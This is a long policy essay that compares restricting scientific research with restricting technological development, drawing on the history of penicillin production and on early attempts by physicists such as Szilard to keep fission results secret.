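# Restricting Research or Restricting Development: Which Better Reduces the Risk from Dangerous Technology

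## How a discovery becomes a usable technology, and where a restriction can act

A restriction on research tries to reduce the risk from a dangerous technology by keeping people from discovering something or from sharing what they discover. Governments classify results, journals withhold details and funders refuse grants. A restriction on development doesn't limit the knowledge itself but limits the work of making it usable, for example by controlling materials, forbidding tests or licensing factories. Governments have tried one or the other on nuclear weapons, missile defence, pathogens and cryptography. Scientists and officials now argue about both for artificial intelligence and for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. Which restriction reduces risk more relative to its drawbacks depends a good deal on what it takes to turn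 a finding into a working device, which varies by technology.

### Research, development and deployment

The standard definitions of research and development (R&D) come from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes and governments use to measure their R&D spending. The manual divides R&D into three parts. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on research and practical experience to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones. In one of the manual's examples, from plastics, studying a class of reactions that link small molecules into long chains is basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to yield a material of the desired strength is applied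 research. Scaling up the laboratory process and working out how to manufacture the material is experimental development.

A coarser division into research, development and deployment is enough for discussing restrictions. Research, whether basic or applied, is work that produces knowledge, such as a theory, a measurement, a proof or a demonstration that something is possible. Development is work that turns existing knowledge into a working device, organism, process or system, and it includes prototypes, testing and scaling up. This definition is wider than the OECD's third category, which ends where the work stops being novel and becomes routine engineering. Deployment is using the finished technology or releasing it to others.

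It is often unclear where development begins and ends. The same staff in the same unit often do all three of the OECD's kinds of work, and some projects involve two of them. The manual counts making a gene-editing tool from knowledge of how enzymes edit DNA as experimental development, though a biologist might well call it research. For the end of development, the OECD gives the example of a fighter bomber. After the first pre-production aircraft has flown, the maker may need up to ten more airframes to fit the plane into an air-defence system. Some of that work is novel and some is routine, and the OECD leaves the line between them to "engineering judgement".

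These categories would also be difficult to use in a law. The OECD sorts projects mainly by the expected use of the results, which is reasonable in a survey where people describe their own work, but an inspector cannot observe an expected use. Two laboratories could run the same experiment, one out of curiosity and one with a product in mind, and a ban that followed the statistical definitions would treat them differently. A workable restriction probably has to name things that an outsider can observe, such as a material, a quantity or a kind of test.

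### Where the money goes

Most R&D money goes to development. In the United States the share is two-thirds, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the government's statistics office for science, NCSES. In China it is about four-fifths, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025).

| | United States, 2023 | United States, 2024 (estimate) | China, 2024 |
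|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $138bn (15%) | $145bn (15%) | 250bn yuan (6.9%) |
| Applied research | $174bn (19%) | $180bn (18%) | 431bn yuan (11.9%) |
| Experimental development | $625bn (67%) | $668bn (67%) | 2,952bn yuan (81.2%) |
| Total | $937bn | $993bn | 3,633bn yuan |

These two countries account for 59% of the world's R&D spending, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. Basic research has since risen slightly as a share of China's R&D spending, reaching 7.08% in 2025 according to the science minister's figures, reported in Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026).

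The figures depend on how firms and universities classify their own work, and some American firms recently removed from their reports spending that had never met the definition. The figures also exclude routine pre-production engineering and factory construction, so turning a finding into a mass-produced product costs more than the development row shows. Because they are averages, they don't fit every technology. Development takes a smaller share of spending in cryptography, where a published method is close to the finished product, and took a larger share in the Manhattan Project, which spent roughly $2 billion to build the first atomic bombs.

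### Penicillin, 1928 to 1945

Penicillin, the first true antibiotic, is a harmless and well-documented example. On 3 September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, returned from holiday to find a dish of bacteria with a clear ring around a patch of mould. He found that juice from the mould killed many harmful bacteria, and he published his findings in June 1929. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, his article mentioned treating patients only briefly, and penicillin seemed most likely at the time to be used for separating one kind of bacteria from another in the laboratory.

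Anyone with access to a library could now read the finding, and Fleming sent samples of the mould to whoever asked, but nobody had a drug. The active substance was unstable, Fleming's assistants never got beyond crude solutions, and a London biochemist, Harold Raistrick, also failed to purify it. Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, counts a decade without progress. Some of that delay had little to do with chemistry. Interest in antibacterial drugs had waned by the early 1930s and recovered only when another family, the sulfa drugs, proved to work.

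In 1939 Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford set out to purify penicillin. Their team grew the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and processed up to 500 litres of filtered broth a week. The biochemist Norman Heatley extracted the penicillin from the broth into a solvent and then back into water, and Edward Abraham removed the remaining impurities. The team infected eight mice with streptococci and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the four treated mice were alive. The American Chemical Society dates the mouse experiment to 1940 and Gaynes to May 1939; the Oxford paper appeared in August 1940. In February 1941 a policeman named Albert Alexander became the first patient to receive the Oxford penicillin. He improved within days but died after the supply ran out.

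By early 1941 the research had succeeded in showing that penicillin worked, but a university department working at full capacity could not make enough to save one man. British industry had none to spare for the work in wartime. That summer Florey and Heatley took the problem to the United States, where they ended up at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in fermentation.

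The Peoria staff raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mould corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling. They also wanted to grow it throughout a stirred, aerated tank, because growing it only on the surface of a liquid took an enormous number of shallow vessels. Producers were using thousands of flasks or milk bottles a day, according to MIT Technology Review. Florey's mould made only traces of penicillin when submerged, so the laboratory screened other strains, including samples from around the world, and found the best one on a mouldy cantaloupe from a Peoria fruit market. Researchers elsewhere improved that strain further with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

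The engineering problems came next. Bubbling air through corn-steep liquor produced severe foam until the drug company Squibb found an additive that stopped it. The tanks needed new cooling and mixing systems, and purification could destroy as much as two-thirds of the penicillin. John L. Smith of Pfizer complained that "the mold is as temperamental as an opera singer" and listed the trouble at every other step. Pfizer nonetheless opened the first commercial plant for large-scale tank production in Brooklyn on 1 March 1944. It had a head start because it had made citric acid from another mould since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*.

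American penicillin output rose more than three-hundredfold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The price of a dose fell from $20 in July 1943 to 55 cents three years later, according to USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*.

The cost is harder to establish. A first-person recollection published by Columbia University gives a second-hand figure from Florey, who said that getting penicillin into production cost over eight million dollars of federal money, plus the drug companies' own spending. He was answering a sceptic who had remarked, with some justification, that it cost nothing to discover.

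Nearly sixteen years passed between Fleming's discovery and the Brooklyn plant, but that gap is a poor guide to how long development takes, because hardly anyone was trying to develop the drug for most of the 1930s. Once two governments and a group of large firms wanted it badly, it took under three years to get from Florey's arrival in America to tank production.

### What separates a finding from a device

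Five things were missing in 1929, and some mix of them is missing for most technologies: materials, equipment, capital, organisation and skill.

Some materials are easy to obtain, such as corn-steep liquor, which was a waste product. The mould looked much scarcer. In a Department of Agriculture collection of 1,000 *Penicillium* strains, only one besides Fleming's produced penicillin. A scarce input like this can be a chokepoint, meaning that a project needs it and a government can monitor or withhold it. Enriched uranium is the classic example. Equipment can also be a chokepoint, and capital can be one less often.

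Organisation mattered in the development of penicillin. In 1943 the War Production Board, the agency that ran American war industry, looked into more than 175 companies, picked 21 for a penicillin programme and gave them top priority for building materials. An earlier government committee had spent two years trying to persuade firms to share what they learned, with mixed results. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, describes three of four companies at a meeting in October 1941 as non-committal about sharing. Two years later, Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime research effort, still complained that the firms had not made their manufacturing processes generally available.

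Skill is the least visible item. Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied, as in a paper, a blueprint or computer code. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice, and people pass it on mainly by working with someone who has it. The Oxford papers were explicit knowledge. Heatley also passed on knowledge in person. He stayed in Peoria for six months and then joined Merck for several more, where he taught the company Oxford's method of measuring penicillin's strength. It is now impossible to say how much of what he brought could have been written in a letter. Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of knowledge, because a factory's unpublished recipe and a technician's practised skill both look like "know-how", although only the recipe can leak as a document. The failure of several well-funded weapons programmes suggests how much tacit knowledge can matter.

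The war also came close to testing what happens when one of these inputs is withheld. The British government tried to keep the means of making penicillin from Germany, although Fleming and the Oxford team had already published. Florey believed that nobody there could make penicillin without the mould. Fleming had sent a culture to a Dr Schmidt in Germany in the 1930s, but Schmidt could not get it to grow. When German officials asked a Dutch fungus collection for its strain in 1942, the collection sent one that made no penicillin, and French scientists did the same in early 1944.

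Gaynes reports that the Germans succeeded anyway by October 1944, after which Allied air raids crippled mass production. Lacking the strain may well have delayed them, though nobody can say how much of the delay came from that and how much from Germany's other wartime shortages.

A yeast company in Delft, in the occupied Netherlands, had more success. When its scientists began in 1943, the only publication they had was Fleming's 1929 article. In January 1944 the fungus collection sent them its strains. They tested 18 and found a different species that produced penicillin. A colleague later passed them a Swiss journal with details of the Allied work, and from July 1944 they were making the drug in milk bottles. Because they already knew fermentation, a fifteen-year-old paper and a set of moulds gave them much of what they needed. The strain was a weaker chokepoint than Florey had thought,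 since other moulds could replace it.

### Why the flow also runs backwards

In its Frascati Manual, the OECD warns against treating basic research, applied research and experimental development as a sequence, because development can inform basic research and people learn new things when they apply knowledge to a problem. The manual uses the term "feedback R&D" for the further development work that follows when trials of a nearly finished system go wrong.

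Penicillin partly followed this pattern. Pfizer was producing it in large tanks in 1944, but chemists established the structure of the molecule only in 1945. Alongside the programme to produce penicillin from mould, the American government paid nine firms, two universities and a federal laboratory to work out that structure and synthesise the drug, a route it favoured as more likely to succeed. The project failed during the war, but according to Sampat, what the chemists learned helped make possible general synthesis in the 1950s and a valuable family of later drugs.

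Research and development overlap, which complicates restrictions on either. A ban on development will also prevent people from learning some things, including how the technology fails and how to make it safe. A rule that permits "research" may permit more than its drafters meant. In 1940, for example, the Oxford penicillin laboratory was in effect a small factory.

### Where a rule can act

Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. A fermentation tank, for example, can produce a medicine or a weapon. Research findings are also dual-use, and more so the more fundamental they are, because basic results tend to have the widest range of applications, and the researcher may not know any of them yet. A rule that acts early therefore tends to restrict more of the harmless uses along with the harmful one. A rule can act at roughly seven points.

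- Funding. In August 2001 President George W. Bush confined federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Private money stayed legal.
- Doing the research. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 forbade scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days.
- Publishing it. Governments occasionally restrict the publication of basic research for reasons of national security, as the OECD notes in its definition of the category.
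- Access to inputs. The War Production Board decided which firms got scarce construction materials for penicillin plants.
- Testing. A drug regulator can refuse permission for a trial in people, which leaves a company with a compound it may study but cannot sell.
- Production. A government can require a licence to manufacture a drug and inspect the factory before granting one.
- Use. When penicillin went on general sale in Britain on 1 June 1946, buyers needed a prescription.

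Rules on funding, conduct and publication restrict research, rules on testing and production restrict development, and rules on use restrict deployment. Controls on inputs can restrict research or development, because a laboratory and a factory may need the same material in different amounts. Governments often combine several of these measures. During the Second World War, the American authorities allocated building materials for penicillin plants, chose the producers and rationed civilian supply through one Boston doctor, Chester Keefer, who released the drug only where other treatments had failed. They lifted the last of these limits in March 1945, when there was enough penicillin to supply ordinary pharmacies.

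## The arguments for restricting research and the arguments for restricting development

People who want to restrict research usually argue that any later restriction comes too late. Once a finding is public, nobody can withdraw it, the cost of exploiting it falls, and more people stand to gain from its use. People who would rather restrict development reply that inspectors can see a factory but not an idea, and that scientists and officials rarely know in advance which ideas are dangerous.

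### Publication is irreversible

Explicit knowledge is easy to copy. A government can seize a stock of uranium or close a plant, but it can't collect every copy of a paper or erase what readers remember. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A scientist who is unsure whether a finding is dangerous therefore has a reason to wait, because she can still publish it next year but can't take the knowledge back once she has published it.

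Irreversibility alone doesn't make a publication harmful, though. Fleming's penicillin article couldn't be recalled once it was published, but a decade passed before anyone could make a drug from it. A paper adds to the danger only if it gives some reader information that they didn't have, wouldn't soon have found anyway, and have the means to use. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for findings that amount to a nearly complete recipe.

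Some evidence suggests that secrecy can keep knowledge scarce. The American government has put secrecy orders on some patents since at least the 1930s, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952 formalised the practice. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg judges that the orders appear to have kept inventions out of the public domain, and that they reduced follow-on invention and commercial use even after officials rescinded them. That lasting reduction is also a drawback, because some of the lost work was presumably harmless.

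### Costs fall until many people can pay them

A finding that only a government can exploit today may be usable by a company in ten years and a student in thirty, as equipment gets cheaper and methods improve. Bostrom considers the extreme case, in which almost anyone can exploit a finding. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Nobody could have removed glass, metal and batteries from the economy. The tiny fraction of the world's population who would have wanted to destroy a city, out of hatred, for extortion, through delusion or just to see what happened, would still have been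 a lot of people.

Bostrom generalises from this case in his vulnerable world hypothesis, according to which continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin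 Hanson is sceptical that technology is making such scenarios more likely and warns against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom argues that a research ban would fail to stop the glass-and-battery bomb, even though the case seems to favor restricting research because controls on materials would be useless. To persuade many of his colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government banned nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, universities would have to close their physics departments. The dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, some would work it out, and one of them would boast about it or publish it in protest. Spies would carry the secret abroad, where other scientists would discover it anyway. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", and the general remedies he examines are far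 more intensive policing and stronger global governance. He says almost nothing in the paper about their downsides.

He does support giving up particular lines of work, such as laser isotope separation, which enriches uranium with lasers. Any method that enriches uranium with less energy or in a smaller plant would make a secret weapons programme easier, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for it. Such research matters a great deal to the comparison because it can destroy the chokepoint that a development control depends on.

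How easy a technology must be to make before it becomes intolerable depends on the damage from one use. Bostrom imagines a world in which a semi-skilled team of five could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

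### Research creates interests that push towards use

A research programme employs people and gives them reasons to want the next stage. Opponents of research on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, have stressed this. Harvard scientists planned a small outdoor experiment with the Swedish Space Corporation, partly to test whether a material would reflect sunlight usefully and whether it would damage the ozone layer. According to Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention*, nobody thought the experiment posed an environmental risk, and five outdoor experiments had preceded it. Opponents still wanted to stop it because they saw it as the first step on a slippery slope to deployment. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

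The premises of the slippery-slope argument are that research makes deployment much more likely and that deployment would be wrong. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* identifies "normalization" as the mechanism opponents most often have in mind. Once officials weigh geoengineering alongside cutting emissions and adapting to warming, they become more likely to use it, even if the evidence doesn't support its use.

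According to the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, neither premise is obviously true. Scientists don't yet know whether spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would be harmful on balance, and more research may be the only way to find out. Institutions can also stop a project after the experiments but before deployment. Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, defends opponents of the research by reading their case as an appeal to precaution, which needs different evidence from a prediction that research will lead to deployment. Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, thinks research could start a slippery slope toward deployment but notes that few people have studied how this would happen.

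There is still little evidence for this slope. The general point about interests seems sounder, but it may apply better to development than to research, because a laboratory group that wants another grant is a weaker lobby than an industry with factories and customers.

### Early control is easier, but early knowledge is poor

David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) contains the best-known statement of the problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, a society can easily change how the technology develops but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and changing it is difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and want it to continue.

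Advocates of restricting research can cite Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control early, when its effects are hardest to predict. The difficulty of prediction counts against them, because at the research stage nobody has seen the technology work and its main use may not be apparent, as with penicillin in 1929. A regulator who acts on a finding that early may forbid something harmless or miss something dangerous.

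Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse and correct, rather than concluding that governments should act as early as possible. He also studied what makes mature technologies inflexible, including long lead times, large scale and competition. Building one pilot plant before committing to fifty would apply his advice. A restriction on development can sometimes come late enough for a prototype to provide some evidence of harm, but before many people depend on the product. That doesn't work if the prototype itself could cause the disaster. There is also no distinct early stage to regulate if research and development happen together. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) raises a related objection, questioning the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power because the relationship between science, technology and innovation is changing.

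In *Risk and Fear*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2021) argues that a government may restrict research to prevent harms that would come only from the technology's use. She adapts the ethical framework for research on human subjects to new technologies. She accepts that scientific uncertainty makes it difficult to prove or disprove that a line of research will end in a disastrous use, but concludes that a government may restrict research because of public fear before there is enough evidence to establish the risk.

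The comparison with research on human subjects has some force, since few people think a scientist's freedom includes exposing others to danger. But a medical researcher can usually identify the people at risk and ask for their consent, and the danger comes from the experiment itself. With a new technology, the harm depends on what other people do later, perhaps after several opportunities to stop them. Public fear may also depend more on publicity than on the actual danger. Pamuk's position shows at most that early restrictions can be legitimate, and a government would still have to decide whether a later restriction would reduce the risk enough with fewer drawbacks.

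### Development is costly and visible

A development programme usually needs buildings, materials, specialised equipment and tests, all of which outsiders can look for. Scientists can do much of their research with paper and a computer, so a research ban is hard to verify. This difficulty influenced the 1972 treaty on missile defence. If a project costs so much that only a few governments and large firms can afford it, an agreement needs only their consent, and inspectors need to watch only their sites.

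Sandberg's survey of past bans broadly supports this argument. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective.

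Two of his examples show the difference. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Gamblers could get round the rule, but it kept a large market aimed at Americans from growing, because most payments had to pass through a small number of regulated firms. The trade in recreational drugs does not depend on any such group of firms. Criminals still make and sell the drugs widely after decades of enforcement, and have devised new ones to evade the law.

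The drug laws also provide an argument for restricting research, because they drastically reduced scientific research into the banned drugs but had much less effect on production. Sandberg concludes that research and commercialisation are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves, since researchers mostly work openly in organisations that try to obey the law, and want grants and prestige. So a research ban may be easier to enforce on most scientists than the difficulty of verification suggests, although it works best on the people least likely to misuse the results.

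Governments and firms have also stopped developing technologies more often than people tend to remember. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of delayed or abandoned technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a planned bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Maas thinks his list is probably an undercount, because weapons that nobody built are less well known than failures of arms control.

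Most of these programmes ended after people understood the basic idea. That may mean restraint is easier at the development stage, when continuing requires more funding, though restraint at the research stage would also leave fewer records. Maas also says that the motives are hard to separate. Some governments acted because they feared the risks or had treaty commitments. Others thought the technology was too expensive or unworkable, so their decisions are weak evidence of whether a government would give up something it expected to succeed.

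### Research is unpredictable and others can repeat it

Restricting basic research gives up benefits that nobody can predict. Supporters can answer that they need only forbid narrow lines of work whose main use is already clear, as Bostrom proposes for laser enrichment. That answer is persuasive where such a line exists, but many dangerous findings come from work with a different purpose.

Work that one government or funder stops may also continue elsewhere. According to Sandberg, after the United States limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research, states funded the work themselves to keep researchers from moving abroad, and the field continued in the United States and elsewhere.

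Secrecy fails when other people make the same discovery, as American academics did with public-key cryptography after British government mathematicians had secretly found it. But rediscovery can take a very long time. Maas notes that the flying shuttle, a simple improvement to the loom, appeared in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving. Rediscovery is probably quickest where many capable people are already working on the same problem with the same tools, which is also where others are most likely to notice when researchers stop publishing.

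### When defenders need the same knowledge

People who favour openness often argue that defenders need to understand an attack before they can stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a framework for checking whether this is true in a given field. They compare how much a publication helps people misuse a technology with how much it helps others prevent the misuse.

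How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other. It also depends on whether they can absorb and apply what they read. A paper may contain everything an attacker needs, or it may be useless without further skills and a large investment. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the finding but not to make it themselves.

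Defenders benefit under the same two conditions, but they also need a solution. The publication has to bring more people or money to the search for one, and an effective solution has to be possible and cheap enough to spread.

Software flaws meet these conditions well. Attackers may well find a flaw on their own, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to everyone. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. This flaw was much harder to deal with, because the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, which building managers would have had to replace one by one.

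Publishing research favours the attacker more in nuclear engineering. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine that scientists had openly published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but not much better at protecting their own, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help a country build defences. They do note that nuclear weapons can also deter attack. In biology, the effect of publishing depends on the pathogen, since only some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against.

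The claim that defence needs the same knowledge is therefore true of some fields and false of others. Where it is false, restricting publication does little harm to security, but it may do a lot of harm by reducing the general benefits of open science, which Shevlane and Dafoe leave out. They also concentrate on deliberate misuse and set aside dangers such as military instability.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That seems right for a community able to set common rules. It is less convincing when a competent rival outside the community will publish regardless, because the restriction then delays publication by only a few months. Their advice also allows a scientist to publish a basic result while withholding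 the detailed method or ready-made tools, or sharing those only with other scientists.

### Freedom of inquiry, and the law as an instrument

Some scientists and philosophers oppose restrictions on research because they value scientific freedom. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, distinguish two versions of the argument. The first is that knowledge is valuable for its own sake and grows best when scientists choose their own questions and publish what they find. The second is that free research is justified by its benefits to health and welfare, and that even a power to censor that is never used could scare people away from useful work.

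Evans and colleagues argue that neither objection is absolute. They give the example of a laboratory that discovers an easy way to synthesise a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. It is hard to believe that the value of publishing the method must exceed any possible harm. They also doubt that scientists and journals should have the final decision, because judging the risk may require classified information that scientists and journals don't have, and because publication advances scientists' careers and adds to publishers' profits.

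Evans and colleagues are equally worried about governments. Authoritarian states routinely justify censorship by claiming that the banned speech is dangerous, which is the kind of crude cost-benefit argument a biosecurity agency might use. They want restrictions to come with oversight and accountability so that an agency can't rely on its own estimate of the danger. The risk of censorship weakens the case for restricting research but doesn't defeat it. Controls on a chemical or a machine raise this problem much less often, although they also interfere with people's freedom.

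Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope argue in *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009) that law is a poor means of banning research, for five reasons. Legal definitions are too imprecise for complex work that changes quickly. A national law is hard to enforce on research done in many countries. The effects of banning one branch of science are hard to predict. Legislatures are slow to act and slow to correct outdated rules. Legislators and regulators can be swayed by influences that have little to do with the risk.

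Several of these objections also apply to development. Legislatures are just as slow to regulate factories, and manufacturers lobby at least as hard as scientists. The objections about definition and prediction seem more serious for research, because it is easier to specify a quantity of uranium in a statute than to describe an unwelcome discovery. As alternatives to legal bans, Marchant and Pope suggest professional norms, codes of conduct, restrictions on publication and moratoria that scientists start themselves. Some of these also restrict research.

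### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. If he is right, restrictions on research and restrictions on development only delay these capabilities, and their value depends on what happens during the delay.

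This is the idea behind differential technology development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Sandberg describes three kinds of technology to speed up. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power station. Defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes make it unnecessary. He suggests that vaccines could have come before long-range sea voyages, and that the inhabitants of the Americas would then have escaped massive pandemics. Bostrom wants scientists to avoid bioweapons and laser enrichment, think twice before advancing DNA synthesis machines, and work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

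The policy requires someone to tell dangerous technologies from protective ones in advance, which raises Collingridge's problem again. Bostrom admits that the policy makes no sense if each technology's effects are a complete surprise. In his metaphor of drawing balls from an urn, the balls must have a texture that gives some clue to their colour. The policy also can't provide a lasting solution where destruction stays easier than protection. Where it does apply, it is a reason to judge a restriction by how much it delays dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and a broad research ban may delay both equally.

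### A model of falling cost

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of restriction differ. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real technology. Suppose that a dangerous project costs $2 billion today, that research and cheaper equipment reduce the cost by 20% a year, and that the project becomes intolerable once it costs $20 million, because many small groups could then pay for it. If C is today's cost, T is the threshold and r is the yearly fall, the number of years until the cost reaches the threshold is

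t = ln(C/T) ÷ −ln(1 − r)

Here C/T is 100, so t is 4.605 ÷ 0.223, or about 20.6 years. Restricting research reduces r, while restricting development raises C, for example by forcing a project to smuggle its materials or hide its plant.

| Restriction | Cost today | Yearly fall | Years to $20 million | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2bn | 20% | 20.6 | – |
| Research limits that halve the fall | $2bn | 10% | 43.7 | 23.1 |
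| Research limits that mostly fail | $2bn | 18% | 23.2 | 2.6 |
| Development control that multiplies the cost by five | $10bn | 20% | 27.9 | 7.2 |

The research limits gain more time because they slow the fall in cost, and the effect accumulates every year. The development control raises the cost by a fixed factor without slowing its fall, so it gains the same 7.2 years whether the project starts at $2 billion or $200 million. It would have to multiply the cost by about 172 to gain as much time as research limits that halved the rate of the fall.

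Limits on research keep that advantage only if they slow the yearly fall in cost to below about 15%, the rate at which they equal the fivefold control. They may not do so if scientists in other countries carry on. The limits also have to start early. If a government waits a little over 14 years, until the cost has dropped to about $84 million, halving the yearly fall gains no more time than multiplying the cost by five. After that, the development control gains more.

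The model assumes that money can always overcome a development control. But if a government can completely deny access to an input, such as fissile material, a group with $20 million still cannot build a bomb, and the delay lasts as long as the denial does. New research can end the delay by finding a substitute for the input or an easier way to make it. The threshold also means little when the danger comes from a few rich states rather than many small groups.

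Rediscovery doesn't fit a smooth yearly fall in cost either. Someone may independently find a secret method that suddenly halves the cost, after which years of secrecy no longer matter. Or everyone may overlook the method for decades.

The largest omission is the defences that people build in the meantime. Suppose a vaccine or some other protection needs 20 years of research at the normal pace. The danger arrives after 27.9 years with the development control, nearly eight years after the protection. If the research limits also halve the pace of defensive work, the protection takes 40 years and the danger arrives after 43.7. The protection is then ready less than four years before the danger, despite the much longer delay.

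## Nuclear weapons: secrecy about the physics and control of the material

Scientists and governments have tried both kinds of restriction on nuclear weapons. In 1939 and 1940 a group of physicists tried to keep the physics of the bomb out of the journals, and in 1946 Congress wrote secrecy into law. Restrictions on development have mostly targeted fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb needs. Secrecy seems to have delayed other countries by a few years at most. Control of the material has probably done more, though alliances and most governments' lack of interest in the bomb have helped it a good deal.

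### Szilard asks for silence, 1939

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. They published within weeks, and nuclear physicists saw that the next step was to measure how many new neutrons each splitting, or fission, released. If there were enough to split further atoms, uranium could sustain a chain reaction and perhaps explode.

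Leo Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, wanted physicists to keep that measurement to themselves. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard had already persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists showed little enthusiasm because they found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

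In January 1939 Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would happen and thought it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume that it would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, but he asked for very little. He wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

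The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay printing. Fermi disliked this but agreed to abide by the majority. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled the French a fuller plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would hold them until publication was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr went along too, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

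Joliot refused. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he expected that someone else would publish first, which could cost his group the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department backed the pact. The French had also seen a mistaken press report that a group in Washington had already announced the result. That April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

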